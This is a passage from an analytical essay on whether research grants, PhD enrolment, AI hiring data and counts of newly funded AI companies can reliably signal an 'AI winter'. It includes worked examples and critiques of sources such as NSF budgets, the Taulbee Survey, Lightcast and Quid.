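A stable total can also hide a change in what the money pays for. In the fiscal 2026 request, AI funding in NSF's computer science directorate was $285 million, down 17% from $342 million in 2024. Over the same period, AI funding rose from $20 million to $50 million in biology and from $2 million to $24 million in the geosciences. Some of this increase may reflect real growth in the use of AI by other sciences, but some may be relabelling, since researchers have a good reason to describe their projects as AI when AI is a protected category in a shrinking budget.

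AI was again the best-protected field in the request for fiscal 2027, though its funding would still fall by 32% from fiscal 2025. NSF's discretionary budget would fall by 55% overall, with cuts of 70% to advanced materials and manufacturing, 40% to biotechnology and 37% to quantum information science. Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) reported that the White House had put AI and quantum computing at the top of its research priorities for fiscal 2027.

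The FY 2027 budget request would shift Energy Department money towards equipment. The department's Office of Science would lose 13% but get a new office for AI and quantum research and $1.2 billion for seven AI supercomputers, according to *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request*, a summary from Duke University. If those machines are counted as AI research, the federal total for AI research could rise while fewer scientists receive grants.

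If Congress had accepted these cuts, AI researchers at universities would have lost money. That loss should count under a definition of an AI winter that ignores causes, but it would not have shown that the government had lost faith in AI, since other fields were to lose more. AI's share of the budget helps to distinguish a broad cut from a loss of faith in AI. At NSF, the 2027 request would raise AI's share from about 11% to 17% while cutting its funding. At DARPA, the 2026 request would have lowered AI's share of computing research from 24% to 16%.

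### Europe and China

European figures were still rising in 2024. Stanford HAI puts public AI contracts in European countries at about $3.7 billion between 2013 and 2024. The United Kingdom accounted for $1.6 billion, including $454.4 million in 2024, more than four times its annual average over the previous eleven years. Germany committed $206.6 million in 2024, about 40% of its total for the period.

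These are contracts, which may include software that a ministry buys for its own use, so they are better evidence of government demand for AI than of support for research. For the United States, Stanford HAI counts both contracts and grants, which together came to $20.4 billion over the same twelve years.

China's public research grants are harder to compare. The state's guidance funds invest in companies, so figures for them are a poor measure of university research funding.

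### Can grants still signal a winter?

Public grants are now tiny compared with private investment. The federal government spent an estimated $4.2 billion on AI research in fiscal 2025, while private investors put 68 times as much into US AI companies in 2025. Not all of that investment pays for research, and company accounts rarely separate AI research from other kinds, so an exact comparison is impossible. But if the federal government stopped funding AI research, the total of federal funding and private investment would fall by only 1.4%. At their current rate, the largest technology companies' capital expenditure equals the federal sum about every two days.

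A cut in grants would therefore have little effect on AI companies in the short run. It might even result from their success, if politicians decided that such a rich industry no longer needed public support.

Research grants are still worth tracking because they pay for training, including doctoral places, which companies depend on but have less reason to fund. AAU (2026), an association of research universities, puts NSF's spending on future AI researchers and research infrastructure at $700 million a year. A cut could leave industry short of trained people several years later.

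Grants also support work that investors currently ignore. NSF's 2027 plans include AI theory, interpretability (the study of how AI systems reach their outputs) and designs "beyond deep learning". Most of this work may never make money. But if deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems, stalled, some of the alternatives would probably come from such projects, much as neural networks survived the years when they were out of fashion. A fall in this funding would not reliably show that a winter had begun, but it could prolong one.

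The best reason to include grants in a test is that they depend on scientific reviewers' judgments of whether a project is worth doing, rather than investors' judgments of whether a company will make a profit. Nvidia's investments can raise several market indicators at once, but they do not change NSF's budget. A fall in both investment and AI's share of research grants would therefore be stronger evidence of an AI winter than a fall in two kinds of investment.

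That independence is limited. The National Science and Technology Council describes federal AI research as work that "intentionally complements industry investments", and the White House considers competition from other countries when it sets priorities. A government could protect AI grants for strategic reasons long after researchers had lost interest.

The figures also arrive too late to serve as an early warning. NITRD published its actual spending figures for fiscal 2024 in May 2026. With the same delay, the first full count of agencies' AI spending in fiscal 2026 will appear around May 2028.

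## What do PhD applications and enrolment show?

Enrolment can fall steeply during an AI boom. By autumn 2026, US graduate programmes in computer and information science had lost 27.1% of their students in two years and undergraduate programmes had lost 18.4%, according to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Investment in AI companies was then at a record high, and the number of computer science doctorates had reached a record in 2025.

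### From application to doctorate

Application totals mainly reflect students' interest, but they can also rise because nervous applicants each apply to more universities. The Council of Graduate Schools' *Graduate Enrollment and Degrees 2025* counts completed applications, so someone who applies to ten universities is counted ten times.

The number of offers a department makes depends on its funding and how many students its staff can supervise. Most US doctoral students in computing receive a stipend, often from a professor's research grant, so a department cannot take more students just because more apply. New enrolments depend on how many people accept and whether those from abroad can get visas. Total enrolment also includes students who entered in earlier years and have not yet left.

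The table uses data from the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, a yearly survey of university computing departments in the United States and Canada. The figure for offers covers all 141 departments that responded, while the other figures cover a fixed group of 63.

| Series | What mainly limits it | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Applications, all computing | Student interest | 35,490, up 78% since 2022 |
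| Offers, all computing | Funded places and supervisors | 5,955 |
| New students, computer science | Offers, visas and competing jobs | 1,446, down 15% in a year |
| Total enrolment, computer science | Earlier entry and time to degree | 10,056, up 5% in a year |
| Doctorates, computer science | Entry five or six years earlier | 1,351, up 16% in a year |

Together, the departments that responded received about eight applications for every offer they made, so a moderate fall in applications would still leave plenty of candidates.

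### How long a fall in entry takes to appear

Suppose universities admit 1,000 doctoral students a year. Half finish after five years and half after six, and nobody drops out. In year 1, admissions fall by 30% and stay at the lower level. The brackets show how far each series is below its starting point.

| Year | New students | Total enrolment | Doctorates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 5,500 | 1,000 |
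| 1 | 700 (30%) | 5,200 (5%) | 1,000 |
| 2 | 700 (30%) | 4,900 (11%) | 1,000 |
| 3 | 700 (30%) | 4,600 (16%) | 1,000 |
| 4 | 700 (30%) | 4,300 (22%) | 1,000 |
| 5 | 700 (30%) | 4,000 (27%) | 1,000 |
| 6 | 700 (30%) | 3,850 (30%) | 850 (15%) |
| 7 | 700 (30%) | 3,850 (30%) | 700 (30%) |

Under the 30% rule, the number of new students gives a signal in year 1, total enrolment in year 6 and doctorates awarded in year 7. Applications might give a signal slightly earlier than new-student numbers if students had lost interest, but not if universities had cut funded places.

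If entry recovered to 1,000 in year 2, total enrolment would never be down by more than about 5%, and doctorates would be down by 15% in years 6 and 7. Neither series would signal a winter, because students who start together do not all finish in the same year.

Computer science may be near the start of such a sequence. The number of new doctoral students fell by 15% in the autumn of 2025, while the number of doctorates awarded rose because the large groups that universities admitted in the early 2020s were finishing. The Computing Research Association expects the smaller intake to reduce the number of doctorates in the early 2030s.

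The record total enrolment partly reflects when students were counted. The survey's totals are for the academic year 2024–25 and its new-student figures are for 2025–26, according to the Computing Research Association, so the total does not yet include the smaller intake. The record also depends on which departments are included, because total doctoral enrolment in computing fell by 2.2% in a wider group of 123 departments.

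The association follows a fixed group of departments because a change in which departments respond can look like a change in enrolment. But larger, research-intensive departments may respond more regularly, so the fixed group may not be typical. The response rate can also be misleading. It rose from 50% in 2024 to 62% in 2025, even though the number of responding departments fell from 157 to 141, because the association invited far fewer departments.

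### Figures for AI alone

Most enrolment figures cover computing as a whole. The National Student Clearinghouse, a non-profit that collects records from US colleges, puts AI students in the broad category of computer and information science. The Taulbee Survey ranks AI and machine learning first among the specialties of new PhD graduates, but its figures for applicants and new students don't separate AI.

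Stanford HAI, which counts AI doctorates separately, reports that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024. If their degrees took five or six years, these graduates started between about 2016 and 2019, well before ChatGPT. The increase therefore cannot show what students thought of AI research in 2025.

Stanford HAI found that 63% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2024 and 32% into academia. It also reports that industry's share had stayed flat since 2022 and that all the growth had gone to academia. These statements conflict, because if industry had hired the same number of people in both years, its share would have dropped by about 18%.

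The jobs new PhDs take can also wrongly suggest a downturn. Across computing, industry's share of new PhDs with known jobs fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025. An observer in 2024 might have concluded that companies were losing interest in researchers, even though private investment in AI was rising by 45%.

### The fall of 2025 and 2026

The decline in 2026 was specific to computing. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) shows that total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly and that health subjects grew at every level. The table combines those results with 2025 figures from Higher Ed Dive and two National Student Clearinghouse publications, *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026) and *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026).

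| US enrolment, change from a year earlier | Autumn 2025 | Autumn 2026, preliminary |
|---|---|---|
| Computing undergraduates at four-year colleges | −8.1% | −12.4% |
| Computing graduate students | −14.0% | −10.4% |
| Undergraduates, all subjects | +2.4%, preliminary | +0.6% |
| Doctoral students, all subjects | +1.1%, preliminary | −0.5% |

Falls in graduate enrolment of 14.0% and 10.4% compound to 23% over two years, not 27.1%. The two-year figure probably comes from a different set of colleges. *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth* (Palmer and Knott, 2026) reported that only about 46% of institutions had submitted data for the October release. Final figures are due in January. With a threshold of 25%, only the 27.1% figure would count as a signal.

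"Graduate students" here mostly means master's students. In the Taulbee Survey, they made up 77% of computing graduate students in 2024 and accounted for 97% of the next year's decline. The 27% fall is therefore a poor measure of the change in the number of people training to do research.

The best evidence on new doctoral students in 2026 covers all subjects, not just computer science. Doctoral admissions at 55 members of the Association of American Universities fell by 15%. If computer science admissions fell by the same proportion, the number of new doctoral students at the 63 Taulbee departments would be 28% below its 2021 peak, just short of the 30% fall the rule requires.

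### Jobs, visas and funded places

Weaker job prospects explain the undergraduate decline best. *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026) reports that about 7.1% of recent computer science and computer engineering graduates were unemployed. Visa policy is unlikely to be the main cause. Two-year colleges have few international students, yet their computing enrolment fell by 12.3%, almost exactly as much as at four-year colleges.

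Goldman Sachs economists also found that students moved away from computing and towards healthcare and engineering in 2025–26. No such shift was visible before 2024–25 (Fortune, June 2026).

This evidence does not prove that AI caused the decline. The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years* reports that Jacob Light, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, found the first fall in about two decades in data on more than 50 million course sections. He warned against treating the fall as proof that AI was responsible. Hollingsworth and Forster attribute part of the high unemployment to the huge number of students who enrolled during the coding boom. An oversupply of programmers could put students off even if AI had taken no jobs.

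Visa policy matters more for graduate programmes. *US universities face international student enrollment decline* (Hindustan Times, 2026) cites visa delays, stricter screening and a proposed $70,000 fee for the permit that lets foreign graduates work in the United States. *US international student enrollment drops 9%; Indian admissions also decline* (Sunil, 2026) reports that international enrolment was down 9% in November 2026.

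Visas could explain most of the 15% fall in new computer science PhD students, on a rough calculation. About 70% of new students whose residence is known come from abroad. Business Standard cites an estimate that new foreign enrolment at US universities fell by 17% in autumn 2025. If computer science lost the same proportion of its international PhD entrants and no domestic ones, entry would fall by about 12%. The 17% covers all subjects and levels, though, so the true effect could be quite different.

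Besides visa problems, a lack of funding probably helps explain why universities didn't fill the empty places. For autumn 2026, international applications to doctoral programmes at the Association of American Universities' members fell by 21%, but domestic applications rose by 3%. Computing departments had about eight applications per offer in 2025, so with enough money they could probably have replaced many of the missing students. The number of National Science Foundation awards fell by a fifth, which probably reduced the number of funded places. Departments may also have had fewer supervisors, since the Taulbee Survey found 6.6% fewer assistant professors and 5.4% fewer full professors in its fixed group. Late visa refusals could also have left some places empty.

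Master's students pay their own fees more often than PhD students do. New caps on federal loans for graduate students took effect in 2026, and several experts expected them to reduce enrolment. The caps cannot explain the steeper fall in graduate computing enrolment a year earlier.

### New degree names and early hiring

Some students have moved into degrees with other names. At the University of California, the number of computer science majors fell by 6% in 2025, to 12,652. San Diego was the only campus to avoid the decline and the only one with an AI major, GovTech reported.

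The number of computer science majors at Berkeley fell by 21%. *At Berkeley, the enrollment dip*, which draws on a California Magazine article, attributes the fall to limited places. Total enrolment including two related programmes (electrical engineering and computer sciences, and data science) grew by nearly 1,000 between 2020 and 2025.

Switching to AI degrees probably explains little of the national decline, because the federal classification of degrees lists artificial intelligence under computer and information sciences. Data science has its own category outside computing, so students who choose it may not be counted in the computing total. But four-year computing programmes lost about 53,000 students in autumn 2025 alone, and it would take a great many programmes like Berkeley's to offset that loss.

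Interest in AI can also grow among students taking degrees in other subjects. Fortune (2026) reported in August that professors were busier than ever teaching AI to these students, some of whom were taking it as a minor. Enrolment figures by main subject would not show this.

Companies may also be hiring talented people before they earn a doctorate. Someone who skips the PhD reduces applications, and someone who leaves before finishing reduces total enrolment without adding to the number of doctorates awarded. None of these series counts either group directly. The 78% rise in applications between 2022 and 2025 makes a general loss of interest unlikely, but companies could still be attracting a small number of the strongest candidates.

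### Computer science after 2000

The last comparable fall in computer science followed the collapse of internet shares in 2000. Earlier editions of the Taulbee Survey recorded about 16,000 new computer science majors in autumn 2000 and about half as many in autumn 2006. Technology shares reached their lowest point in 2002, so student interest was still falling four years into the recovery. An enrolment test would have detected the downturn late and shown it continuing long after investors had returned.

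Total undergraduate enrolment in computing has fallen by 18.4% so far. If it kept falling at the 2026 rate, it would take about four more years to lose half its students. Total enrolment changes more slowly than the number of new majors, so the decline in student interest may already be closer to that of the early 2000s than these figures show.

In the early 2000s, enrolment fell after investment did, but in 2025 and 2026 it fell while investment was rising. Poor prospects for new programmers are a plausible cause both times. Students may be responding to the jobs they expect to get and paying little attention to investment in technology companies.

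### Conferences and migration

Conference attendance can respond faster than degree counts, because researchers decide each year whether to go. Falling attendance was one of the clearer signs of the second winter. Stanford HAI tracks 16 major AI conferences and found that their total attendance rose in 2024, even though ICCV, a computer vision conference held only in odd-numbered years, did not meet.

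Online meetings make conference attendance hard to compare over time. Suppose a conference attracts 10,000 people in person one year, 25,000 online the next, when nobody has to travel, and 12,000 in person the year after. Attendance falls by 52% in the third year, enough to look like a winter, even though 20% more people attend in person than in the first year.

Stanford HAI includes online participants in its conference attendance totals and warns that organisers find them difficult to count. Figures for in-person attendance alone would be easier to compare, but they stop growing once the venue is full. Conferences' share of AI publications also fell from 36.6% in 2013 to 23.8% in 2024, although some recent papers may not yet have been assigned to a conference.

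Migration measures where AI researchers work, not how many there are. According to Stanford HAI, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, with an 80% drop in the last year alone. For every 100 people who moved in 2017, about 11 moved in the latest year, down from about 55 the year before.

The 30% rule would therefore have signalled a US winter even before that last drop. Yet US companies received most of the world's private AI investment in 2025. Researchers who stay in Toronto or Beijing can still work on AI, so the worldwide number of AI researchers need not change. The series also covers only arrivals, so it cannot show whether the number of researchers already in the United States is falling.

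### Leading, lagging or moving the opposite way

New enrolments can fall within a year when students lose interest or universities lose funding, but they can also fall because AI is succeeding. Many students are leaving computing while AI systems do much of the coding that companies once gave to new graduates. During the second winter, people might have taken a similar fall as a sign that the technology was failing.

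Applications could also rise during a winter. If AI companies suddenly stopped hiring, graduates who could not find work might at first apply for funded PhD places in AI instead. Domestic applications to computing PhD programmes grew by 44% between 2022 and 2025, while entry-level programming jobs were becoming harder to find.

The number of doctorates awarded is the worst of these series for detecting the start of a winter. If a winter began in 2027, universities would probably keep awarding large numbers of doctorates until about 2030, as students who entered before the recent decline finished their degrees.

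A better measure would compare the number of new doctoral students in AI with the number in all subjects. This would remove some of the effect of visa rules and science budgets, but some would remain because computing depends heavily on international students. The Taulbee Survey would have to collect new students' intended specialties from departments to make this comparison possible.

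## What does hiring show?

Hiring figures can change within weeks of a downturn, much sooner than figures for research grants or doctorates. But most published figures for AI hiring count job ads that mention AI, and many of those jobs don't involve building it. Companies may also hire fewer people because AI works well, so a fall in hiring doesn't always mean that AI is failing.

### Counting AI jobs

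The most widely used figures come from Lightcast, a company that collects online job advertisements. Lightcast counts a posting as an AI job if it includes at least one skill from the company's list of AI skills, according to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026). A marketing job that lists experience with generative AI therefore counts as much as a job designing new models. The figures leave out jobs that companies don't advertise online, probably including some of the most senior research posts.

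Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, searches postings for AI terms. LinkedIn uses its members' profiles, so its figures describe people who have changed jobs. The table gives US figures from Indeed Hiring Lab's *US Labor Market Trends* (2026), Lightcast's *Tracking the Agentic AI Explosion in Jobs*, and Stanford HAI, which publishes the Lightcast and LinkedIn data.

| Measure | US figure |
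|---|---|
| Postings that list an AI skill (Lightcast) | 2.6% of all postings in 2025 |
| Postings that contain an AI term (Indeed) | 5.4% at the end of April 2026 |
| Postings for specialised AI occupations (Lightcast) | 0.3% in the first quarter of 2026 |
| Growth in AI hiring relative to all hiring (LinkedIn) | +9% in 2025 |

The 2.6% represents about 995,000 postings, an estimate based on California's 170,881, which were 17.2% of the national total. In the information sector, which includes software and media companies, the share rose from 7.8% in 2024 to 13.2% in 2025.

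LinkedIn's 9% measures growth in AI hiring relative to all hiring, so AI hiring itself did not necessarily grow by 9%. If all hiring had fallen by 20% and AI hiring by 13%, the figure would still be about +9%. A test based on this figure could therefore miss a large fall in AI hiring if hiring elsewhere fell even more.

### Building AI and mentioning it

Specialised AI occupations account for 7% of the demand for AI skills that Lightcast measures, and existing occupations account for the rest. If employers stopped advertising for AI specialists, the number of AI postings would fall by 7%, far too little to trigger the 30% rule. But the 7% understates how many people build AI, because companies often give that work to software engineers with ordinary job titles.

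Indeed Hiring Lab analysed the text around mentions of AI in a sample of several hundred thousand job postings from July 2024 to June 2025. About 52% concerned building AI or using it directly. Roughly 25% gave no clear context, as when a company called itself "AI-first", and 14% mentioned AI because the employer used it for recruiting. In food preparation, 95% of the mentions were about recruiting tools. The 52% includes managers who write prompts as well as engineers who develop models, so it is not a count of people who build AI.

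A new law in Ontario raised the share of job postings that mention AI without creating any AI work. Since January 2026, the Working for Workers Four Act has required employers with at least 25 staff to disclose in job advertisements whether they use AI to screen or select applicants (Wilson, 2026, *Ontario*). According to Indeed Hiring Lab, the share in Ontario rose from 9% in October 2025 to 28% in May 2026. It also rose from 4% to 12% in the rest of Canada, partly because large retailers began using the same wording everywhere.

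Indeed's researchers say that in Ontario their tracker now mainly measures the use of AI in recruitment. This is easy to miss from the numbers alone. In *AI job postings by country*, Poleg uses the same data on a public dashboard and describes AI-related roles as a growing share of postings, "led by Canada". If Ontario repealed the law and the share returned to 9%, the drawdown would be 68%, without anyone losing an AI job.

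Changes in vocabulary cause a similar problem. Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2026* says the company added 24 skills to its list for the 2026 AI Index. Demand for "agentic AI" (systems that carry out tasks on their own) grew enormously in 2025, while demand for "chatbot" skills fell. With a fixed list, the count would shrink as old terms went out of use, even if companies were hiring more AI staff. Updating the list avoids this, but part of any increase may then come from the new terms.

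Employers are also naming particular products. Dynamic Business' *Show your work(flow)* reported in October 2026 that mentions of Claude on the Australian job site SEEK had risen by 274% in one quarter. Employers may eventually stop mentioning such skills because they take them for granted, much as few advertisements now ask for experience with email. A count of AI postings would then fall even though AI was in common use.

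### The hiring slump of 2022–2023

The number of AI postings and their share of all postings can lead to different conclusions, as they did after the technology hiring slump of 2022–2023. Indeed Hiring Lab found that US postings mentioning AI almost tripled between February 2020 and March 2022, then fell until they had grown no more since 2020 than postings in general. Total postings were well below double their 2020 level, so the number of AI postings must have fallen by more than 30%.

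The 30% rule would have signalled a winter at about the time ChatGPT came out. AI job postings fell faster than other postings, so their share of all postings fell too. Corporate investment in AI was also falling then, so a quorum rule that required both investment and hiring to fall could have given the same false alarm.

The number and the share of AI postings diverged during the recovery. By December 2025 the share had reached a record 4.2%, but the number was still about 20% below its 2022 peak. It was 134% above its February 2020 level, compared with almost 200% at the peak. Total postings were only 6% above their 2020 level. Someone who looked only at the share would have missed that the recovery in AI postings was incomplete.

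The share of job postings that mention AI can rise because total postings fall. At the end of 2025, there were about 45% more technology postings that mentioned AI than in February 2020, but 34% fewer technology postings overall, so the share that mentioned AI had more than doubled. The fall in total postings alone would have raised the share by about half.

Australia had the same combination in October 2026. Job advertisements on SEEK were down 6.4% in a year, while those that mentioned AI skills were up 72.6%, according to Dynamic Business' *What SEEK's new jobs data reveals about which roles AI is taking*. These figures imply that the AI share of advertisements rose by 84%. The number of AI advertisements is the better measure for detecting a winter, because it falls when employers want fewer AI workers, whatever happens to other jobs. The share helps to show whether AI hiring is doing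 worse than the rest of the market.

### Fewer jobs because AI works

Unlike most technologies, AI can do some of the work of the people who develop it. By September 2025, the number of US software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its 2022 peak, while the number of older developers kept growing, according to a Stanford HAI report. The report's summary dates the fall from 2024, but its detailed section uses the 2022 peak.

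The figures come from payroll records that *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) has since extended to June 2026. The paper's main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks AI could take over or speed up, then divides them into five groups. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three grew by 10%. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups. The gap was 15% in July 2025.

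Overall employment rose by about 6% in the sample, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Among young workers, employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where people mostly use it to assist their own work.

Layoffs that companies attribute to AI are a poor measure of this effect. A company that hired too many people may prefer to blame AI than admit the mistake. Counting layoffs would also miss most of what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, because young workers suffered mainly from reduced hiring, and the rate at which they left exposed jobs fell. Expectations of job cuts are no more reliable. About a third of the organisations in a McKinsey survey cited by Stanford HAI expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year, but in nearly every function the expected cuts were larger than those of the previous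 year.

The same effect could occur in AI laboratories, where AI systems are doing a growing share of the research. Suppose a laboratory employs 1,000 researchers and AI raises each one's output by half. The laboratory could then cut its staff by 33%, to 667 people, without producing less research, and the cut would still trigger the 30% rule. It might instead keep all 1,000 people and do more research.

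### Interest rates, over-hiring or AI

The timing of the fall in junior hiring is one reason to look for explanations other than AI. Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI began to fall long before ChatGPT's release. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) dates the rise in unemployment risk for exposed workers to early 2022. Iscenko and Millet also doubt that cautious companies would have changed their staffing so quickly because of a new and unreliable tool. In late 2023, fewer than 10% of large US businesses were planning to use AI to produce goods or services within six months.

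One simpler explanation is that technology companies hired too many people when interest rates were low, then stopped when rates rose. Hires in the US information sector fell by nearly 44% between January 2022 and October 2025, according to S&P Global (2025). Indeed Hiring Lab found that Canadian job postings for recruiters, whom companies need less when they stop hiring, dropped most steeply in 2022, before ChatGPT was available.

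*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applied the same classification of jobs to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, which had nothing to do with generative AI, and found that young workers in these occupations suffered in a similar way. This suggests that employers cut entry-level office and technical jobs whenever they become cautious.

Interest rates explain the later years less well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. They also found that employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changed that figure, and the gap remained when they excluded technology companies and computer occupations.

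Adjusting for education made a much larger difference, cutting the gap from 18 points to about 9, with a wide margin of error. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, so a generally weak job market for graduates might explain part of the gap. But AI may be weakening that market by doing work that people learn at university, in which case the adjustment also removes some of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline.

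Studies of job postings have found less sign of an effect. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor Market Effects of AI?* (Audoly, Guerin and Topa, 2026) found little indication of a separate AI-driven fall in US labour demand. The Federal Reserve's *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* found no reduction in postings at companies or in industries that had adopted more AI, though it looked only at totals, which could hide losses in particular occupations. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard, cited in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), concluded that AI adoption was not the main cause of the decline in early-career employment.

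These results may be compatible with the payroll figures, because a company can keep advertising for developers while choosing more experienced ones. Indeed Hiring Lab found that US software postings rose by almost 15% after the launch of Claude Code in February 2025, while all postings fell by 7%. Senior jobs accounted for 71% of the increase in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026. Software postings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level.

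The early fall therefore looks mostly like a reaction to over-hiring and higher interest rates, while AI is a more plausible cause of the widening gap since 2024. Neither explanation involves companies losing interest in AI, so a test that counted junior developers would have wrongly signalled a downturn in AI.

### Narrower measures

Openings for research scientists at a fixed list of AI laboratories would come closer to measuring demand for people who build AI. The raw data exist. Rachitsky (2026), in *State of the tech job market*, uses a private dataset of openings at more than 9,000 technology companies, and found in November that demand for engineers had stalled. A similar count of research posts would be fairly easy to make, but nobody seems to publish one regularly. It would also miss some hires, since a laboratory can hire ten people through one advertisement or recruit a rival's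 staff without advertising.

Pay for experienced researchers could help distinguish an AI winter from automation. If AI replaces junior staff but makes senior researchers more productive, senior pay should hold up or rise. If companies are giving up on AI, senior pay should fall. The payroll data used by Brynjolfsson and colleagues cover base pay, which excludes the bonuses and shares that often make up a large part of leading researchers' earnings. But if shares are included and make up most of a researcher's pay, a halving of the share price sharply reduces measured pay even when the employer wants the researcher as much as before.

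Salary surveys leave out some of what companies pay for talent. In July 2025 Google hired key staff from Windsurf, a start-up that made AI programming tools, and agreed to pay $2.4 billion to license some of its technology, according to Stanford HAI. That fee was probably partly a payment for the staff.

Staff cuts at several leading laboratories at once would be stronger evidence of an AI winter than a cut at one. Hanson's DeepMind topic was weak because it relied on a single laboratory. A test might require at least three of five named laboratories to reduce their research staff by 20% within a year. The test would need a rule for laboratories that merge or move staff to a parent company.

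Outsiders could estimate these numbers from professional profiles. The second dataset that Rachitsky uses records hires, departures and promotions for 124 million people. But profiles can be out of date, and job titles do not always show who does research. Company accounts are more reliable but slower to appear, and they usually give only total staff, which would rise if a laboratory cut 200 researchers and hired 300 salespeople.

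Even simultaneous cuts in research staff would not prove that a winter had begun, because better AI could let every laboratory manage with fewer researchers. Spending on computing would help to distinguish a winter from this kind of success. A laboratory that had replaced researchers with AI systems would need computers to run them, so its computing budget should hold steady or grow. In a winter, laboratories would probably cut both staff and computing.

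## What does the number of AI companies show?

The number of AI companies can fall while the industry grows, so a falling count is weak evidence of an AI winter. A fall in the share of ordinary businesses that use AI would be stronger evidence, although AI use was widespread even during the second winter.

There are four distinct counts. Three cover companies that make or sell AI: those newly funded in a given year, those in existence, and those that close or are acquired. The fourth covers other businesses, such as banks and shops, that use AI.

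The numbers of companies entering, leaving and operating in an industry can move in different directions. Suppose an industry has 10,000 companies, with 3,000 entering and 1,000 leaving each year. If entries halve to 1,500, the drop counts as a winter under the 30% rule, yet the industry still gains 500 companies that year. If entries stay at 3,000 and departures triple to 3,000, the industry stops growing, but the count of new companies doesn't change.

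### Newly funded companies

The best-known series is the AI Index's yearly count of newly funded AI companies, which uses Quid's data. The count rose from 495 in 2013 to 1,234 in 2018. The table combines the latest figure from Stanford HAI with earlier figures from the Index's 2025 edition, as reproduced by the bank MUFG.

| Year | Newly funded AI companies | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
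| 2020 | 1,406 | +17% |
| 2021 | 1,876 | +33% |
| 2022 | 1,601 | −15% |
| 2023 | 1,891 | +18% |
| 2024 | 2,049 | +8% |
| 2025 | 3,499 | +71% |

The count fell in 2022 by only half as much as the 30% rule requires. By 2023 it had passed its 2021 level, although private investment was still 28% below its peak. The count therefore did not give the false alarm that corporate investment gave. One reason is that every company counts equally. Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion in its first round in 2025 but added only one to the total, the same as a start-up that raised $2 million.

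Counting each company equally also gives the United States less weight. It had 1,953 of the newly funded companies in 2025, or 56%, much less than its share of private investment. If the US number halved and other countries' numbers held steady, the world count would fall by 28%, slightly too little to count as a signal.

MUFG cites PitchBook figures of 7,176 AI venture deals worldwide in 2025 and about 10,000 in 2021, a fall of roughly 28% between the two years, even though deal value was a record in 2025. Quid's count of newly funded AI companies was 87% higher in 2025 than in 2021. The two counts are not directly comparable, because deals include later rounds for older companies and the databases define AI differently. PitchBook may also raise its 2025 count as it learns of more small deals from that year. Anyone betting on "the number of AI start-ups" would need to name the database.

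Quid finds AI companies by searching company descriptions and websites for keywords, according to Our World in Data's *Newly-funded artificial intelligence companies* (2026). A maker of accounting software can therefore be counted if it advertises AI features on its home page, and companies have more reason to do this during a boom. Generative AI companies attracted about half of private AI investment in 2025 but accounted for only 97 of the 1,450-company increase in the yearly count. The rest of the increase may include robotics and medical firms as well as ordinary software companies that had started to mention AI, but the published totals don't separate these groups.

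In a winter, this effect would probably reverse. Companies would remove the term from their websites, as many did in the 1990s, and the count would fall faster than the number of firms doing AI work. The count could also fall if companies switched to new terms. Giella notes that chief executives have taken up "superintelligence", which a fixed keyword list might miss.

The funding threshold of $1.5 million slowly pushes the count up because it is not adjusted for inflation. US consumer prices rose by about 38% between 2013 and 2025, so a threshold with constant purchasing power would now be about $2.1 million. A company that raises $1.8 million today is counted, although the equivalent amount in 2013, about $1.3 million, would have been below the threshold. Inflation can explain only a small part of a sevenfold increase.

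The threshold is also unclear. Our World in Data describes it as an investment of more than $1.5 million, whereas Stanford HAI describes it as the total a company has raised since 2013. A start-up with three rounds of $600,000 would pass only the second test. The next update is due in April 2027, so any effect of the November 2026 sell-off on new companies won't appear in this series before then.

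### Closures, purchases and hiring deals

The yearly figures add up to about 18,000 companies since 2013, but that sum includes companies that have since closed. Closures are harder to count than new companies because start-ups are more likely to announce funding than closure. A database can assume that a company has closed if it raises no money for several years, but a profitable company might not need to raise any.

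Purchases are easier to find. In 2025 ServiceNow announced plans to buy Moveworks, IBM bought Seek AI, and OpenAI bought the hardware start-up IO for $6.5 billion, according to Stanford HAI. These examples don't show whether more companies were leaving than before. The total value of AI mergers and acquisitions more than doubled that year, but value is a poor measure of how many companies were bought. SpaceX's $250 billion merger with xAI in 2026 was worth more than all the AI mergers and acquisitions of 2025, yet it removed at most one AI company.

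Whether a company that is bought drops out of the count depends on the counting rules. In *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital*, Klepper (2001) counted a car maker as continuing if a company outside the industry bought it. If two car makers merged, he counted one as continuing and the other as leaving, but did not treat the departure as a failure. About 6% of car makers left through mergers or purchases by other car makers.

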